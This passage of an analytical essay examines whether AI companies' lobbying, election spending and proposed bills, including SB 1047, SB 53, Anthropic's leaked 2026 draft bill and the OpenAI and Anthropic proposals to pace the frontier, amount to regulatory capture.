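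Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. Hinton answered Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger, which is hard to explain as a plot by large companies. OpenAI had already written in May 2023 that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. Amodei replied to Sacks that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us". He also pointed to the revenue threshold in the California law that Anthropic had supported.

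### What the companies asked for

In public, OpenAI came closest to asking for control over market entry. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the United States should create an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI systems above a certain level of capability. A licence is the kind of barrier Stigler had in mind, although Altman wanted to spare smaller companies.

OpenAI privately lobbied against stricter AI regulation in Europe. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (TIME, June 2023) reported that the company had sent European officials a paper in September 2022. Lawmakers were considering whether to class general-purpose systems as high-risk, which would have brought strict duties. OpenAI argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". The European Parliament's later text did not class such systems as high-risk by default. This matched what OpenAI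 wanted, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for it too, so the documents don't show that OpenAI caused the change.

The next large test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though the company was not certain. Musk supported the bill.

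SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so very few startups would have had to comply. Its opponents argued that startups would still suffer, because many of them build on models that Meta gives away, and Meta might stop doing so if it could be held liable for what others did with them. Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the ones it covered. Exempting small developers makes it harder to accuse a law's supporters of capture, but it also means the law doesn't address any danger from those developers.

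California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, makes developers report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed it and said it spared smaller companies unnecessary burdens. OpenAI asked Newsom to count a company as compliant if it followed Europe's code of practice or had a testing agreement with the federal government. Anthropic had first published a safety policy in 2023, so SB 53 required less new work from it than from a company starting from nothing. A company that sincerely valued such policies and one that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would both have supported the law.

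Companies have also tried to replace state laws with federal ones. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to ban states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, and the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to do the same. Amodei opposed the ban in The New York Times. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

| Measure | Who it covers | Small developers | What companies wanted |
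|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, passed in 2024 | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above about 10²⁵ training operations | Not exempt, but many open models have lighter duties | OpenAI: no automatic high-risk label |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Models that used over 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train | Exempt in effect | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic cautiously for it after changes |
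| California's SB 53, passed in 2025 | Developers of models that used over 10²⁶ operations | Exempt from the heaviest duties if revenue is $500 million or less | Anthropic for it; OpenAI wanted other commitments to count as compliance |
| Ban on state AI laws, rejected in 2025 | State governments | Relieved of state rules, like large developers | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta for it; Anthropic against |
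| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Developers above 10²⁵ operations that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research | Exempt | Anthropic's own proposal |

The "operations" in the table are the individual calculations a computer performs during training. The limits on cost and revenue matter more for the capture argument. None of the three American proposals for new rules puts its main burden on a startup with $50 million in revenue, so the simple claim that a large company is using paperwork to shut out small rivals doesn't fit these proposals well. However, a company that backs such limits can exempt its smallest rivals and still burden a serious challenger. In an earlier proposal, Anthropic mentioned a revenue threshold of about $100 million. The threshold it chose in 2026 was five times higher and would cover fewer companies.

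OpenAI's position moved away from strict rules. By May 2025, according to The Washington Post, Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before a company could release a powerful model would be "disastrous". Two years earlier he had proposed a licensing agency. If he had warned of an AI disaster to get licences that would shut out competitors, he stopped asking for them just as OpenAI's competitors were catching up.

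### What researchers know about influence

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about regulatory capture. The experts worried mainly that it would lead to weak rules, no rules or rules that favoured some goals over others. They mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers discuss, in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in ten and control of information in nine.

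The warnings matter most in setting the agenda. A company that draws senators into a long discussion of superintelligence may avoid one about copyright or the wages of people who label its data, without having to ask for any barrier to entry. This fits Bender and Hanna's complaint about Schumer's forums better than it fits Andreessen's theory of a cartel. But the study recorded what 17 people believed about influence and did not measure whether lobbying changed any particular law.

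In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that safety work itself can serve this purpose. A company that develops its own tests and safety methods can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. The worry is that, even if the tests are good, a regulator who has no others must rely on the companies to say what counts as safe.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives reasons to expect AI regulation to be especially prone to capture. The technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and lawmakers who know little about it seek advice from companies with a stake in the answer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that other industries could capture an AI regulator too. Lawyers, doctors and universities may all want to stop AI from competing with them and could cite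 safety as the reason.

### Election spending on both sides

AI companies and their investors became major political donors in the 2026 midterm elections. They gave mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a count of $79 million across 68 races for Congress. The donors disagreed with one another about regulation.

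The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light rules and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the nonprofit did not spend the money on elections. This condition has a limited effect because the donation can pay for the nonprofit's other work and free its remaining funds for campaigns.

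By Sledge's count, the networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections, including $21.3 million for or against Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most advanced models. Stan's figures are slightly higher, at more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public First in his favour. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, a South Carolina Republican whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline" also lost, after Leading the Future had spent more on her than on any other candidate in a competitive race.

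*AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes the same contest between the two sides in state races. The industry therefore has no single regulatory strategy. The largest sums came from people who want fewer rules, which fits the experts' worry about weak regulation. Andreessen, who had accused others of using the state to protect themselves, was paying for a campaign to stop states from regulating companies he invests in. That is also regulatory capture if the public would be better off with the state laws, though he would say it would not be.

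The political spending achieved less than either side had hoped. Most of the Republicans whom the networks backed in close races lost, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Political spending shows what donors want but does not reliably predict whether they will get it.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

In June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were no longer enough. He compared advanced models to aircraft and proposed that the government should be able to block a model that fails safety tests. A government agency, or private evaluators authorised and inspected by the government, would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei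 wanted mandatory testing to go further than President Trump's recent order on AI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic's accompanying framework (last row of the table) includes fines that depend on a company's worldwide revenue and grow with repeated violations.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that under the bill the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Evaluators would register with the department, and the companies they assessed could pay them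 as long as payment did not depend on the result.

Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) lists several ways the draft is weaker.

- Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the easiest audits at the lowest price.
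- A court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.
- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act has no such ban, though both bills would override state laws on advanced models, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in Illinois, all of which Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass.

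This is the clearest case in which outsiders can compare a company's public proposal with the text it gave to legislators. In June, Amodei proposed that private evaluators work to agreed standards under government inspection. Anthropic's October draft included neither the standards nor the inspection. Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated research, but that it reads as if Anthropic's business interests had won out over its concern for safety.

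Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that legislators had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill. He said the draft did not contain everything the company wanted in law. He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) was not satisfied with this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, because legislators normally treat such a draft as what the company is asking for.

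The draft hardly fits Sacks's charge. A company trying to keep out rivals would want strict, expensive licences, and critics attacked this bill for having none. The draft fits the other kind of capture better, since it would protect Anthropic from state laws and from a hostile Commerce Department. But it would also create a national duty to let outsiders assess the most advanced models. It is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and stricter than the federal law of the time in some respects but looser in others.

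### A company in conflict with its government

Anthropic had a particular reason to fear officials with broad powers. It had asked the Pentagon to assure it that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with the military. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

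HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the government also imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, even though Anthropic had shown officials a model before releasing it and worked with them to reduce the risks. The government had never before used such controls to limit foreign access to an advanced AI model.

The conflict shows that Anthropic has not captured the administration, though it may still be trying to get favourable laws from Congress. Hashim thinks the company wrote the leaked draft bill to protect itself from a capricious administration that had targeted it, a motive that has little to do with competition. Amodei had asked in June for safeguards against political favouritism in any power to block models. Court review can provide such a safeguard, but it would also slow down an honest official who was trying to stop a dangerous release.

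### Voluntary limits

On 29 September, four days after the Pentagon ruling, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary and applies only to its signatories, so it places no duties on small developers and does not directly keep them out of the market. However, if Congress decides the accord makes a law unnecessary, the companies will have avoided binding rules by making promises they can drop.

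Amodei has since asked for more than audits. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress and acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of building better ones. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas had met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

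In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asks why the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A slowdown could preserve a leader's position, or it could hurt the leader most if limits on capability stopped its next model while competitors caught up. The effect depends on the details of the limit, so one cannot infer a leader's motive merely from its proposing a slowdown.

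OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November. Altman and Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise a limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The suggested measure is perplexity, which comes from the penalty that models receive in pretraining:

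perplexity = e^(average penalty per token)

An average penalty of 1.61 gives a perplexity of 5, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. A penalty of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2. A more capable model usually has a lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid developers from going below some value.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A developer could use reinforcement learning to make a model more capable without improving its predictions, so the limit would push companies towards that kind of training. His objection is technically sound, since an agent can get much better at finding security flaws without getting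 better at predicting web pages. It also serves Anthropic's interest in not adopting a competitor's metric.

An agreement like this would look much the same whether the companies' motives were good or bad. The 2013 race model implies that cautious companies need a binding agreement to stop undercutting each other on safety, but economists would also expect a cartel to agree on limits. A limit far above what small developers can build would not restrict them, which counts against the cartel explanation. But Brockman is a major donor to a network that fights state regulation. His donations and his proposal are consistent if he wants companies to set the limits themselves, and people who worry about weak rules have good reason to object to that.

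### Interests and dangers

Even complete lobbying records would give only a partial picture of what companies want. American companies must report how much they spend on federal lobbying and which issues they raise, but not which side they took. OpenAI's reported total rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, but those figures don't show whether it wanted stricter or weaker rules. Letters and leaked drafts are much more informative, but the public sees them only when someone releases them. Nonprofits that campaign on issues can often keep their donors secret.

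A company's interest in a rule is also weak evidence of how dangerous the thing being regulated is. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, opposed limits on them for years. In 1986, when it was working on substitutes it could sell, it began to support international limits. Yandle's theory explains both positions. The chemicals were destroying ozone both before and after DuPont changed its position, as scientists established by measuring the atmosphere.

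A company's motive for lobbying doesn't show whether its claims about AI are true. OpenAI had a commercial reason to tell European officials that GPT-3 was not high-risk, whether or not it was, and Anthropic would want protection from a hostile administration whether its models were safe or dangerous. Lobbying records would help show how dangerous AI is only if they contained technical evidence, such as the results of a company's internal tests. Lobbying could also change the danger, because a company that succeeds in weakening a safety law may release a model that the law would have stopped.
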